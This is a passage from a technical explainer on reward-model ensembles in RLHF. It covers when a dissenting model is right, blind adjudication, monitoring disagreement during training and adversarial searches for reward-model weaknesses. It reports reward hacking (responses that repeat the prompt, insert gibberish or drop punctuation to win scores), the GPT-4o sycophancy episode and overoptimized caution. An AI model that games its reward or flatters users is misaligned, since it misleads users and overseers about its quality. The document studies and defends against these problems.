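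Agreement among real judges is weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent. When Kohli's nine judges all gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. When at least one judge disagreed, the majority's accuracy fell from 90.9% to 63.1%. A dissent is therefore a good reason to doubt the majority, even when the dissenter is wrong too. Kohli also tried a standard statistical method that infers each judge's reliability from the votes alone, but it was right 1.3 percentage points less often than a simple majority vote on the same questions.

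### How often a minority turns out to be right

In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) had three chat models from different companies answer 1,754 questions from six public tests and debate their answers for two rounds. The final vote was two to one on 686 questions, and the outvoted model was right on 175 of them, or 25.5%. The rate was 14% on a test of pronoun puzzles and 47% on a test of everyday knowledge.

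The team then compared ways of deciding when to overturn the majority.

| Method | Majorities rightly overturned | Majorities wrongly overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Always side with the minority | 175 | 511 |
| GPT-4o reads the debate and decides | 70 | 94 |
| Classifier trained on features of the debate | 39 | 9 |

Using GPT-4o as the judge did more harm than good. The classifier did better, but He and colleagues tuned its threshold for each test on the same predictions they used to report its results, so those results probably overstate its performance. Its most useful features measured how much support each side's arguments gained during the debate. A reward model that outputs only a number provides no comparable information.

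Checking the step where two lines of reasoning diverge seems to work better than asking for an overall verdict. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) tests this on school mathematics problems that the majority got wrong and a minority got right. The method found the right answer in 65% of these cases, compared with 7% for an LLM judge. It also kept the right answer in 97% of the cases where the majority had it.

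A minority of models can deserve far more weight when it rejects an answer than when it approves one. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models check feedback that other models had written on 366 faulty student programs. Most approved over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid. At exactly 96% and 25%, a rejection is 6.25 times as likely when the feedback is invalid (0.25 / 0.04), while an approval is only 1.28 times as likely when it is valid (0.96 / 0.75). If the models' errors were independent, one rejection would outweigh seven approvals.

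Jain and colleagues used the votes to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid. The largest error in these estimates was 4.8 percentage points with a simple majority vote and 2.8 points when any four of the panel's 14 members could veto. They needed human labels to find that four was the best number. Even with the veto, the panel caught only 31% of the invalid feedback.

None of these studies tested reward models, so their rates are only a rough guide to how often an outvoted reward model is right. They suggest that the rate varies widely with the type of question and the direction of the dissent. A developer therefore has to measure it for the specific model, and how to do so depends on why that model might be right.

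### Better information

The dissenting model may be right because it was trained on better medical data or because it has a tool, such as a code runner or a search engine. *JuryProbe* (2026) examines panels of judges that assess facts without consulting any source and can therefore all accept the same false claim. It checks their riskiest approvals against evidence. If the dissenter is the only model that can make such a check, the number of models that disagree with it should count for little.

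This kind of merit is the easiest to test, because someone can look up the fact or run the code.

### A quality that the others ignore

Reward models can also disagree because they measure different things. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) trained reward models on a public Anthropic dataset in which annotators chose the more helpful response in half the comparisons and the less harmful one in the rest. They tested the models on jailbreaks (prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers) and on ordinary helpfulness comparisons.

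| Labels used in training | Share of jailbreaks where the model preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Suppose a panel has four helpfulness models and one harmlessness model. The harmlessness model would be right about nearly every jailbreak but no better than chance at choosing the more helpful of two ordinary answers. A single accuracy figure for all its disagreements with the other models would hide this difference, so the developer needs to ask the adjudicators about helpfulness and harmlessness separately.

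### A group with different preferences

The odd model may also reflect the preferences of a small minority of annotators. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects annotators' choices but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is. In their example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which hurts the students who need it.

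Some invented numbers show how this happens. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and each loses 1 unit of benefit from reading about the grant, while each of the other 20% gains 20 units. The average benefit of mentioning the grant is

0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2

But only 20% of the comparisons favor the answer that mentions it, so under the Bradley-Terry formula that answer scores about 1.39 points lower than the other. The gap would be the same if each low-income student gained 2,000 units, because a comparison records which answer someone prefers, not how much the choice matters to them.

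The paper proves a general version of this. With unlimited comparisons of every pair, a reward model trained in the usual way ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that an annotator prefers that response over another. The name comes from a voting rule that works the same way. The paper also proves that no method using only comparisons can always recover the ranking of responses by average benefit.

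A reward model trained only on low-income students' choices would therefore disagree with a panel trained on everyone's, yet predict those students' choices accurately. The developer can measure whether the odd model predicts a group's choices, but has to decide separately how much those choices should influence the chatbot. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whichever group has the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

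### Separating annotator disagreement from model error

Before concluding that a dissenting model represents a group, the developer needs evidence that the group's members choose differently, because annotators also disagree for other reasons. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats disagreement caused by inattention or unclear guidelines as noise, and disagreement rooted in people's beliefs and experiences as signal worth keeping. Task wording can produce a lot of noise. In *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), the share of responses on which all three annotators agreed about correctness rose from 61% to 75% after the instructions were clarified.

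*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) similarly divides disagreements in its training data, discarding labels that logically contradict each other but keeping those that differ only in degree. For example, it keeps the labels when two annotators prefer the same response but one rates the rejected response "normal" and the other rates it "bad". *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) raises the possibility that some annotators have no preference and answer because the task requires it. It argues that researchers still lack the tools to tell which answers reflect stable preferences.

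The spread of a panel's scores can't make these distinctions. As *RewardUQ* explains, panels measure the uncertainty that comes from limited data, which more data would reduce. To capture noise in the preferences themselves, researchers use reward models that predict both a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response. In Siththaranjan's version, the probability that an annotator prefers A to B is

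Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large σ means that annotators' choices about the response are hard to predict, and it need not shrink as the dataset grows.

Siththaranjan and colleagues use r² to measure the share of the variation in a model's scores that comes from differences between the responses. It was 0.89 for a model trained on the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for one trained on the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for one trained on both. The last model had no information about which instructions the annotators had followed, so its lower r² reveals hidden context. However, the paper's definition of hidden context includes irrational and careless choices, so a low r² doesn't prove that groups of annotators want different things.

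Stronger evidence requires several people's answers to the same comparison. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* uses four public datasets that include such answers. If the odd model reflects a group's preferences, it should predict that group's held-out choices better than the other models do, and better than it predicts everyone else's. Showing some annotators the same pair again a few weeks later would also help, because a choice that changes at random is poor evidence of a preference.

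Training on everyone's labels may not be enough to represent such a group. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines classifiers of hateful and offensive posts. On posts that divided the annotators, about 70% of the predictions matched the majority's label and only about 30% matched any annotator in the minority. Soft labels brought no significant improvement. The paper also warns that averaging separate predictions for each annotator can hide the minority's view. Averaging a panel's scores could likewise hide that view when one of its models has learned it.

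### Blind adjudication

The most direct way to test a dissenting model is to have someone judge the disputed cases without knowing which model preferred which response. The developer finds prompts where the dissenter and the rest of the panel choose different responses from the same set, then pairs the two choices for comparison.

A simple random sample of these pairs would consist mostly of the most common kind of prompt, so it is better to draw a fixed number from each type of prompt and each direction of dissent. The dissenting model may give an unusually low score to the response the panel scores highest, or an unusually high score to one that the other models score as ordinary. The work of Jain and colleagues shows why these two cases need separate records. To estimate an overall rate, the developer then weights each group by how often it occurs in training.

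The adjudicators should see the two responses in random order, without scores or model names. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) describes a similar design for labelling short pieces of text. The researchers choose cases on which language models disagree, then pool and shuffle them. The experts see neither the models' predictions nor the label that led to each case's selection, and they must explain every answer. Explanations would be useful here too, because they can show whether adjudicators agreed with the odd model because of facts, a neglected quality or taste.

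The developer should use an exact check where one exists, such as running the code or verifying the final answer. Other cases need a qualified person, such as a doctor for medical advice. Another language model is a poor substitute because it may share the panel's errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, LLM judges repeated a decision model's confident mistakes in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected by chance.

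The developer should also write down the decision rule before anyone sees a result, including the number of comparisons, how to treat ties and what to do after each outcome. Otherwise, the developer may be tempted to keep adding comparisons until the preferred side is ahead. A simple rule would be to increase the odd model's weight if the whole 95% interval for its win rate lies above 50%, decrease it if the whole interval lies below 50%, and otherwise leave it unchanged.

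Suppose the dissenter's choice wins 34 of 50 comparisons, or 68%. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions in small samples, is

(w + z²/2n ± z × √(w(1 − w)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With w = 0.68, n = 50 and z = 1.96, the 95% confidence interval runs from 54% to 79%. The dissenting model passes, but a model with a true win rate only slightly above 50% could have produced this result. Detecting a true win rate of 60% with 80% probability would take about 200 comparisons.

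The dissenter's win rate in each direction could matter more than its overall rate. If it won 22 of the 25 comparisons in which it scored the panel's favorite low, and its other 12 wins came from 25 recommendations, the interval would be 70% to 96% for its warnings and 30% to 67% for its recommendations. In that case, the developer should trust its warnings and leave its recommendations at their old weight.

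### What 34 wins do not allow

This result can justify a bigger say for the dissenter in cases like those tested. Consider again the response with scores of 1.2, 1.1, 1.0, 0.9 and −2.5. If the chance that the fifth model is right is 68%, the expected quality is 1.05 × 0.32 − 2.5 × 0.68, or about −1.36, and it stays negative even at the lower end of the interval. (The size of the penalty is less certain, because winning a comparison shows that one response is worse than another, not that it deserves exactly −2.5.)

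Training the policy on the dissenter alone would be a serious mistake. The comparisons used ordinary responses from the current policy, whereas training favors the responses that the reward model scores highest. Suppose one response in 1,000 has a feature that the dissenter overrates by 10 points. If the 50 comparisons contain 100 randomly sampled responses, there is about a 90% chance that the adjudicators would never see the feature. A best-of-n search over 12,500 responses would include about 12 responses with the feature and would almost certainly select one of them.

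The odd model also lost 16 of the 50 comparisons, so it already makes errors that training could exploit. The other models may not share those errors, and dropping those models would remove the scores that could reveal the problem.

A win rate also applies only to the policy that wrote the responses. After training has changed the policy, the developer needs to sample new pairs of responses and repeat the test.

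### The GPT-4o sycophancy update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, stoked their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how a minority of the evidence had pointed to the problem before launch.

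OpenAI trains these models on several reward signals, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also included changes to the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested individually. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings can favor agreeable answers, so the new signal probably made the sycophancy worse.

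Before the launch, offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared tests, generally looked good, and users seemed to like the new version in A/B tests, which give it to a small number of people. But some of the expert testers who had spent time talking to the model said its behavior felt slightly off, mainly in its tone and style. OpenAI had not explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of its deployment evaluations measured it.

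OpenAI had to choose between the positive test results and the subjective impressions of a few people. It launched the update and later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

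The favorable evidence was less independent than it looked. OpenAI's A/B tests are partly based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new signal had trained the model to earn. The offline evaluations were not broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy, so their good results were hardly evidence against it. The testers had held long conversations with the model and noticed a habit that the metrics had not captured, as people also did in the later goblin investigation.

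The case doesn't show how often such warnings are right, because OpenAI doesn't report how many harmless updates its testers had also found slightly off, and a false alarm would probably not be made public. OpenAI also calls its explanation an early assessment and reports no experiment isolating the effect of the new reward signal. A blind comparison of the old and new models, with a specific question about flattery, could have checked before the launch whether the testers' unease was justified.

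OpenAI said it would treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It began adding tests for sycophancy to its deployment process and promised to give hands-on testing more weight in final decisions. It also planned to improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, let volunteers try some updates early, and publish the known limitations of even small updates. It did not announce that it would stop using users' ratings as a reward signal.

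## Watching disagreement during training and acting on it

OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update only after releasing it to users. A developer with a panel of reward models can look for this kind of drift during training, because the panel's scores change as the policy's responses change. A single measurement of disagreement means little, so the developer needs earlier measurements to compare it with.

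### What to record at each checkpoint

At each checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy), the developer samples responses to two sets of prompts. One set stays the same throughout the run, and the other contains new prompts. Every reward model scores all the responses.

| Measure | Change worth investigating |
|---|---|
| Each model's mean calibrated score | One model's mean rises much faster than the others' |
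| Rank correlation between each pair of models, within prompts | One model's correlations with all the others fall |
| Disagreement on fixed and on new prompts | Disagreement rises on the fixed prompts |
| Gap between the panel's score and that of a model kept out of training | The outside model's score stalls or falls while the panel's rises |

Tracking each reward model's mean score separately matters because the panel's mean can hide a rise in only one model's scores. If four models' means stay at 0.5 while the fifth's climbs from 0.5 to 3, the panel's mean doubles to 1.0, which looks like steady progress.

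Rank correlations between reward models usually fall during training, as they did in Eisenstein's runs, so a slow decline across all pairs is expected. A faster decline in every pair that includes one model is a better reason to investigate that model.

If disagreement rises only on the new prompts, the prompts may have become more unusual. A rise on the fixed prompts means the policy's responses have changed. The developer should also rescore a set of saved responses each time. Because these responses and their prompts stay the same, any real change in their scores comes from the reward models or the software.

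### A reward model kept out of training

Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) provides an early example of a held-out reward model. The researchers split their human comparisons in half and trained separate reward models on each half, in seven sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They trained policies on scores from the first half's models. The second half's models also scored the policies' responses, but those scores were not used in training.

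The two sets of scores agreed closely early in training, but later the held-out models gave lower scores. The researchers concluded that reward models become easier to exploit as the reward rises, and that larger ones are harder to exploit.

They also called these experiments inconclusive, because both halves could produce models with the same weaknesses. In Eisenstein's best-of-64 test, scorers with the same pretraining revealed only about half as much exaggeration as scorers with different pretraining. A held-out model that shares its pretraining with the panel could therefore miss much of the exaggeration. A model from a different family, trained on different annotators' labels, would be a better choice, though Afrin and Shihab caution that even a held-out judge may not be independent.

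A held-out model also loses value with use. If 100 checkpoints are equally good and their held-out scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest-scoring checkpoint will look about 0.25 points better than it is. If the developer adds the held-out model to the panel after its scores indicate a problem, it will no longer be a separate measure, and the developer would need to replace it.

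For a more rigorous test, Anthropic had crowdworkers compare responses from several checkpoints. This is slower and more expensive, but a few comparisons can show whether the held-out model still matches people's preferences.

### Signals that do not need disagreement

Reward models that extrapolate in the same way can agree on the score of a response unlike anything in their training data. To catch such cases, the developer can measure how unusual the response is.

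The simplest check compares the policy's scores with the range of scores in the reward model's training data. Anthropic's researchers did this after some policies began recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Harmlessness scores were near the top of the range in that data, while helpfulness scores were well inside it. They concluded that they had overoptimized harmlessness and partly solved the problem by training on more helpfulness prompts.

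Another approach uses the reward model's representation of each response, which is the list of numbers the model computes before the score. *InfoRM* (2024) adds an information bottleneck, a training term that encourages the representation to keep information that predicts human preferences and discard the rest. The representations of overoptimized responses then tend to be far from those of the starting model's responses. The method clusters the policy's responses by representation and measures how far the clusters are from the starting model's nearest responses.

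In a later version, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, replaced the clusters with a standard outlier test. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which allows for the normal spread in each direction:

distance² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)

Here s is a response's representation, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the starting model's representations. Suppose a representation has only two numbers, which are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. Moving only the first number 0.5 from the mean gives a squared distance of 0.25, while moving only the second by the same amount gives 25. If the representations are normally distributed, 88% of the starting model's responses would have a squared distance of at least 0.25, but only about four in a million would have one of at least 25.

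The test flags a response when this probability is below a threshold such as 1%. The share of flagged responses, which Miao and colleagues call the Mahalanobis outlier probability (MOP), should therefore be about 1% for the starting model at that threshold. In training runs with four language models, the MOP stayed low at first and rose sharply as hacked responses appeared.

GPT-4 judged which responses were hacked using a list of known habits, such as excessive caution and repetition, so the experiments provide little evidence about unfamiliar kinds of hacking. The method also failed in an ordinary reward model, where outliers were scattered and didn't reliably indicate hacking. A developer can't apply it to an existing panel, but could train one bottleneck model only as a monitor, because that model can measure responses from a policy trained on other reward models.

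Miao and colleagues also lowered the reward during training by a multiple of the distance. With Llama 2 on helpfulness prompts, GPT-4 judged the resulting policy better than one trained on a panel's minimum score in 45.5% of comparisons and worse in 16.7%, with the rest tied. But the penalty discourages anything unlike the starting model's responses, and that could include a new way of answering well.

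### How far accuracy falls on unfamiliar text

In a Scale AI study, *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) measured how much unfamiliar text worsens a reward model's performance. They tested a DeBERTa-based reward model on English posts and summaries, then on versions with one or both translated into French, Spanish or German. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy.

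| Post | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Unfamiliar responses did more harm than unfamiliar prompts. This matters for policy training, which changes the responses much more than the prompts.

The team also inserted, deleted and replaced random words in the summaries. When the summaries were slightly garbled, the reward model's accuracy fell faster than its confidence. When they were badly garbled, its confidence fell too, and its calibration became excellent. Moderately unfamiliar text may therefore be the most dangerous, because the reward model becomes less accurate without becoming much less confident.

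LeVine and colleagues tried to detect unfamiliar pairs from the scores alone, using

energy score = −ln(e^(r₁) + e^(r₂))

where r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two responses. A threshold that caught 95% of the translated summaries also flagged 71% of the English ones. Part of the problem may be that the formula depends on the absolute level of the scores, which Bradley-Terry training leaves free. Adding 5 to both scores lowers the energy score by 5 without changing which response the model prefers.

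### Why most flags are false

Even a much better detector produces mostly false alarms when faults are rare. Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 scores, of which 1% are faulty. If it detects 90% of the faults and wrongly flags 5% of the sound scores, it raises 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty scores | 90 | 10 |
| Sound scores | 495 | 9,405 |

Only 90 of the 585 flags, or about 15%, are correct. If 1% of the summaries were translated, 1.3% of those flagged by LeVine's detector would be translated, so checking flagged summaries would be hardly better than checking random ones.

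Reducing false alarms helps more than detecting more faults. With perfect detection, 17% of flags would point to real faults, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise that share to 65% without any improvement in detection. Acting only when two monitors, each with the 5% false-alarm rate, flag the same score would raise it to 77%, but would catch only 81 of the 100 faults. The two-monitor figures assume that the monitors' mistakes are unrelated, which is doubtful if both react to long responses or unusual formatting.

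The total number of flags can indicate a fault even when most of them are false. With no faults, the monitor would flag about 500 of the 10,000 scores, with a standard deviation of about 22 if the errors are independent. A count of 585 is almost four standard deviations higher, so the developer would have good reason to investigate the run, even though any particular flag is probably false.

Monitoring more measures produces more false alarms. A panel of five models has five means, ten pairwise correlations, two disagreement figures and one held-out gap. If each of these 18 measures has a 1% chance of a false alarm at each of 100 checkpoints, the developer should expect 18 false alarms. Requiring the same alarm at two consecutive checkpoints would cut that to about 0.2 if the fluctuations are independent, but the developer would react one checkpoint later.

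### Matching the response to the evidence

A single flag is weak evidence, so it should trigger only a response that is easy to carry out and undo. More disruptive steps need stronger evidence. The table gives reasonable defaults.

| Response | Evidence that justifies it | What should happen before normal training resumes |
|---|---|---|
| Set a response aside | One flag | A person reviews it, or a rerun gives a sound score |
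| Reduce a model's weight | The same kind of dissent in two separate samples, and failure in a fault test or blind comparison | The model passes those tests on the current policy's responses |
| Pause the run | A confirmed fault in the reward, or a held-out score that falls at two consecutive checkpoints while the reward rises | The developer finds the cause and fixes it |
| Return to an earlier checkpoint | People or exact checks confirm that the policy has learned a bad habit | The developer finds the last checkpoint without the habit |
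| Retrain the reward model | The fault persists when the model runs correctly outside the pipeline | The new version does well on both old and recent responses |
| Clean stored data | The faulty reward helped choose or label examples for later training | The habit is no more common in the data than before the fault |

A serious risk can justify skipping some of the usual checks. For example, if a reversed sign in the reward calculation is giving harmful text high scores, the developer should stop the run immediately rather than wait for a second checkpoint.

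Setting responses aside can distort training if most of the flagged responses come from one kind of prompt. A monitor that wrongly flags most German responses would leave the policy with little training in German, so the developer should track the share of responses set aside for each language and topic.

Reducing a model's weight also changes the scale of the reward. Removing the runaway fifth model in the example would drop the panel's mean from 1.0 to 0.5 even if the policy stayed the same. The developer should recalculate the rewards at earlier checkpoints with the new weights, or the change will look like a sudden decline in quality.

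Correcting the reward doesn't remove what the policy has already learned, so it makes sense to go back to an earlier checkpoint. The old reward curve can't show which checkpoint to choose because the faulty reward model helped produce it, so blind comparisons between checkpoints are a better guide. Going back is not enough if affected responses have entered the fine-tuning data, as responses mentioning goblins did at OpenAI.

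A repaired reward model should first score new responses without affecting the reward. The developer can compare those scores with human judgments and with the rest of the panel over several checkpoints, then restore part of the model's weight in the combined score. The developer shouldn't require the model to agree with the panel, because it may have been added to detect something the others miss.

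### Choosing what people should label

Retraining a reward model usually requires new human labels. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) estimate that one person would need more than four years to label 100,000 comparisons at five minutes each. In their experiment, they found no benefit from spending that time on the comparisons the reward models disagree on, although doing so seems sensible.

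In one study, researchers trained a panel of 417-million-parameter reward models on comparisons of Reddit summaries. An algorithm repeatedly drew 16 unlabelled comparisons at random and selected the most informative one for labelling, until 4,096 had been labelled. One method chose the comparison with the highest variance in the panel's predictions. Another picked a panel member at random and chose the comparison with that member's highest predicted reward, and a third chose the comparison with the least confident prediction. Over five runs, no method did significantly better than random choice.

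To find out why, Gleave and Irving trained a model on all the human labels and treated its predictions as the truth. The rank correlation between the panel's variance and its error against those predictions was at most 0.36. They also note that their method could choose only from existing pairs of summaries, and that newly written pairs might be more informative.

Newer methods create their own responses. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) samples responses from a pool of language models, estimates lower and upper bounds on each response's reward, and lets the developer use different rules for choosing pairs of responses based on those bounds.

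Anthropic used a simpler approach in 2022. Its researchers trained the best policy they could, collected human comparisons of its responses, added them to the old data, and trained new reward models and policies. The new comparisons covered high-scoring responses, where the earlier reward models had been least reliable. Training tends to make a policy's responses less varied, so the team collected responses from several checkpoints at once.

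### Training a policy to fool a reward model

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, describe Adv-RM, which trains a separate policy to find a reward model's mistakes. This attacking policy earns

r₁ − λ × r₂

where r₁ is the score from the model under attack and r₂ is the score from a second reward model. Both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and λ is between 8 and 12. The formula applies only if r₁ is higher than the starting model's average for the prompt. Otherwise the attacking policy gets a much lower reward.

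With a high λ, 93% of attacks succeeded under a strict standard in a test with a gold model, compared with 16% when the two scores had equal weight. With equal weights, the policy can get a high reward from a good response that both models score well but one scores much higher. A high λ pushes it toward responses that the second model scores very low.

The method found odd weaknesses in three leading reward models. Four people judged 50 examples for each attack method, and an attack counted as successful if the target reward model gave a response a higher score than an alternative they thought was better.

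| Target | Attacks that succeeded | A weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | Responses that repeat the prompt |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | Gibberish in the middle of a long response |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | Responses without punctuation |

Attacks on one of these models rarely worked on another, which is encouraging for panels. But the method searches for responses that a second model rejects, so this result can't show that shared weaknesses are rare.

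Bukharin and colleagues then used the attacks to retrain smaller reward models with 8 billion parameters. They added about 1,000 pairs, each with an ordinary response labelled as better and an attack labelled as worse. After two rounds, new attacks no longer worked. Policies trained on the improved reward models kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as before. The policies' best quality rose only slightly, so the main benefit was that training stayed safe for longer. The procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the policies worse.

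No person checked the new labels. The method assumes that the attacked model is wrong and the second one is right, which is risky because the attacked model may be right. If the second model wrongly rejects good answers in an unfamiliar style, retraining will teach the attacked model to reject them too. Having people judge a sample of the pairs before retraining would catch some of these cases.

The paper also found that disagreement barely predicted quality for ordinary responses, where its correlation with the gold score was −0.05, but predicted it much better for the attacks, where the correlation was −0.70. Disagreement may therefore work better as an alarm for extreme cases than as a penalty on every response.

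### A game between two policies

In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (October 2026), Formenti, Agrawal and Garg proposed using two policies to search for errors. The policies play a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. The Leader writes a response, and the Follower reads it and writes an alternative. Five preference models then compare the two responses, each returning a probability that the first is better. Training rewards the Follower when the five models disagree and the Leader when they agree.

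The researchers first checked whether disagreement predicted errors, using a language model's preferences as the correct answers. They trained the five models on separate sets of prompts and tested them on 37,614 new comparisons. The panel was right on 92.0% of the tenth with the least disagreement, 59.4% of the tenth with the most, and 75.7% of all comparisons. A randomly chosen error had more disagreement than a randomly chosen correct prediction 67% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

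These results look better than Gleave and Irving's, but they measure something different. Finding more errors per label doesn't guarantee that a reward model will learn faster from those labels.

Training the two policies increased disagreement on new prompts. The researchers set a disagreement threshold that 10% of the untrained policies' pairs exceeded, and 33.7% of the trained policies' pairs exceeded it. They then had the oracle label 1,600 pairs from each.

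| | Untrained policies | Trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that the panel judged wrongly | 34.3% | 19.4% |
| Pairs above the threshold that the panel judged wrongly | 4.4% | 9.6% |
| The same, where the oracle's preference was strong | 2.6% | 7.0% |

The trained policies produced about twice as many errors that disagreement could reveal as the untrained policies did, but far fewer errors overall. The panel was wrong on 29.7% of the trained policies' pairs above the threshold. A developer who labelled random pairs from the untrained policies, without running the game, would have found errors slightly more often, at 34.3%. The game seems most useful when generating responses is the main expense, or when the developer specifically wants errors that disagreement can flag later.

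Formenti and colleagues did not retrain the preference models on the errors they found, so the benefit for training remains untested. Their experiments also used small models and no human judges.

Both Adv-RM and the Stackelberg method rely on disagreement, so they can miss errors that the reward models share. To find those errors, the developer still needs labels on a random sample of the current policy's responses.

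### What developers have published

In its account of the sycophancy update, OpenAI doesn't give the weights of its reward signals or say how large a conflict between them would stop a training run.

*RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Chinese developer Z.ai, describes a system that chooses one scoring tool for each prompt instead of averaging several. A language model agent picks the tool from a library of reward models and programs. If nothing there suits the task, the agent downloads another reward model or writes a program to check the answer.

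On RewardBench 2, choosing one reward model per prompt was right 90.4% of the time, compared with 87.2% for the best single model and 87.4% for an ensemble. When used to train a Llama model on a mix of mathematics, code, translation and conversation, the system raised the model's average score from 37.8 to 41.7. Training the same model with one general reward model lowered the average to 23.5, and accuracy on school mathematics fell from 60.5% to 11.3%. GPT-5 ran the system and also judged the conversations and some of the translation results, which may have favored the system.

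Before adding a tool to the library, the system checks a reward model's description against its documentation, or tests that a program runs. These checks can catch a tool that doesn't work as described, but they don't compare its scores with human judgments. The system also uses only one tool for each prompt, so there is no disagreement to monitor unless the developer has a second tool score a sample of the responses.
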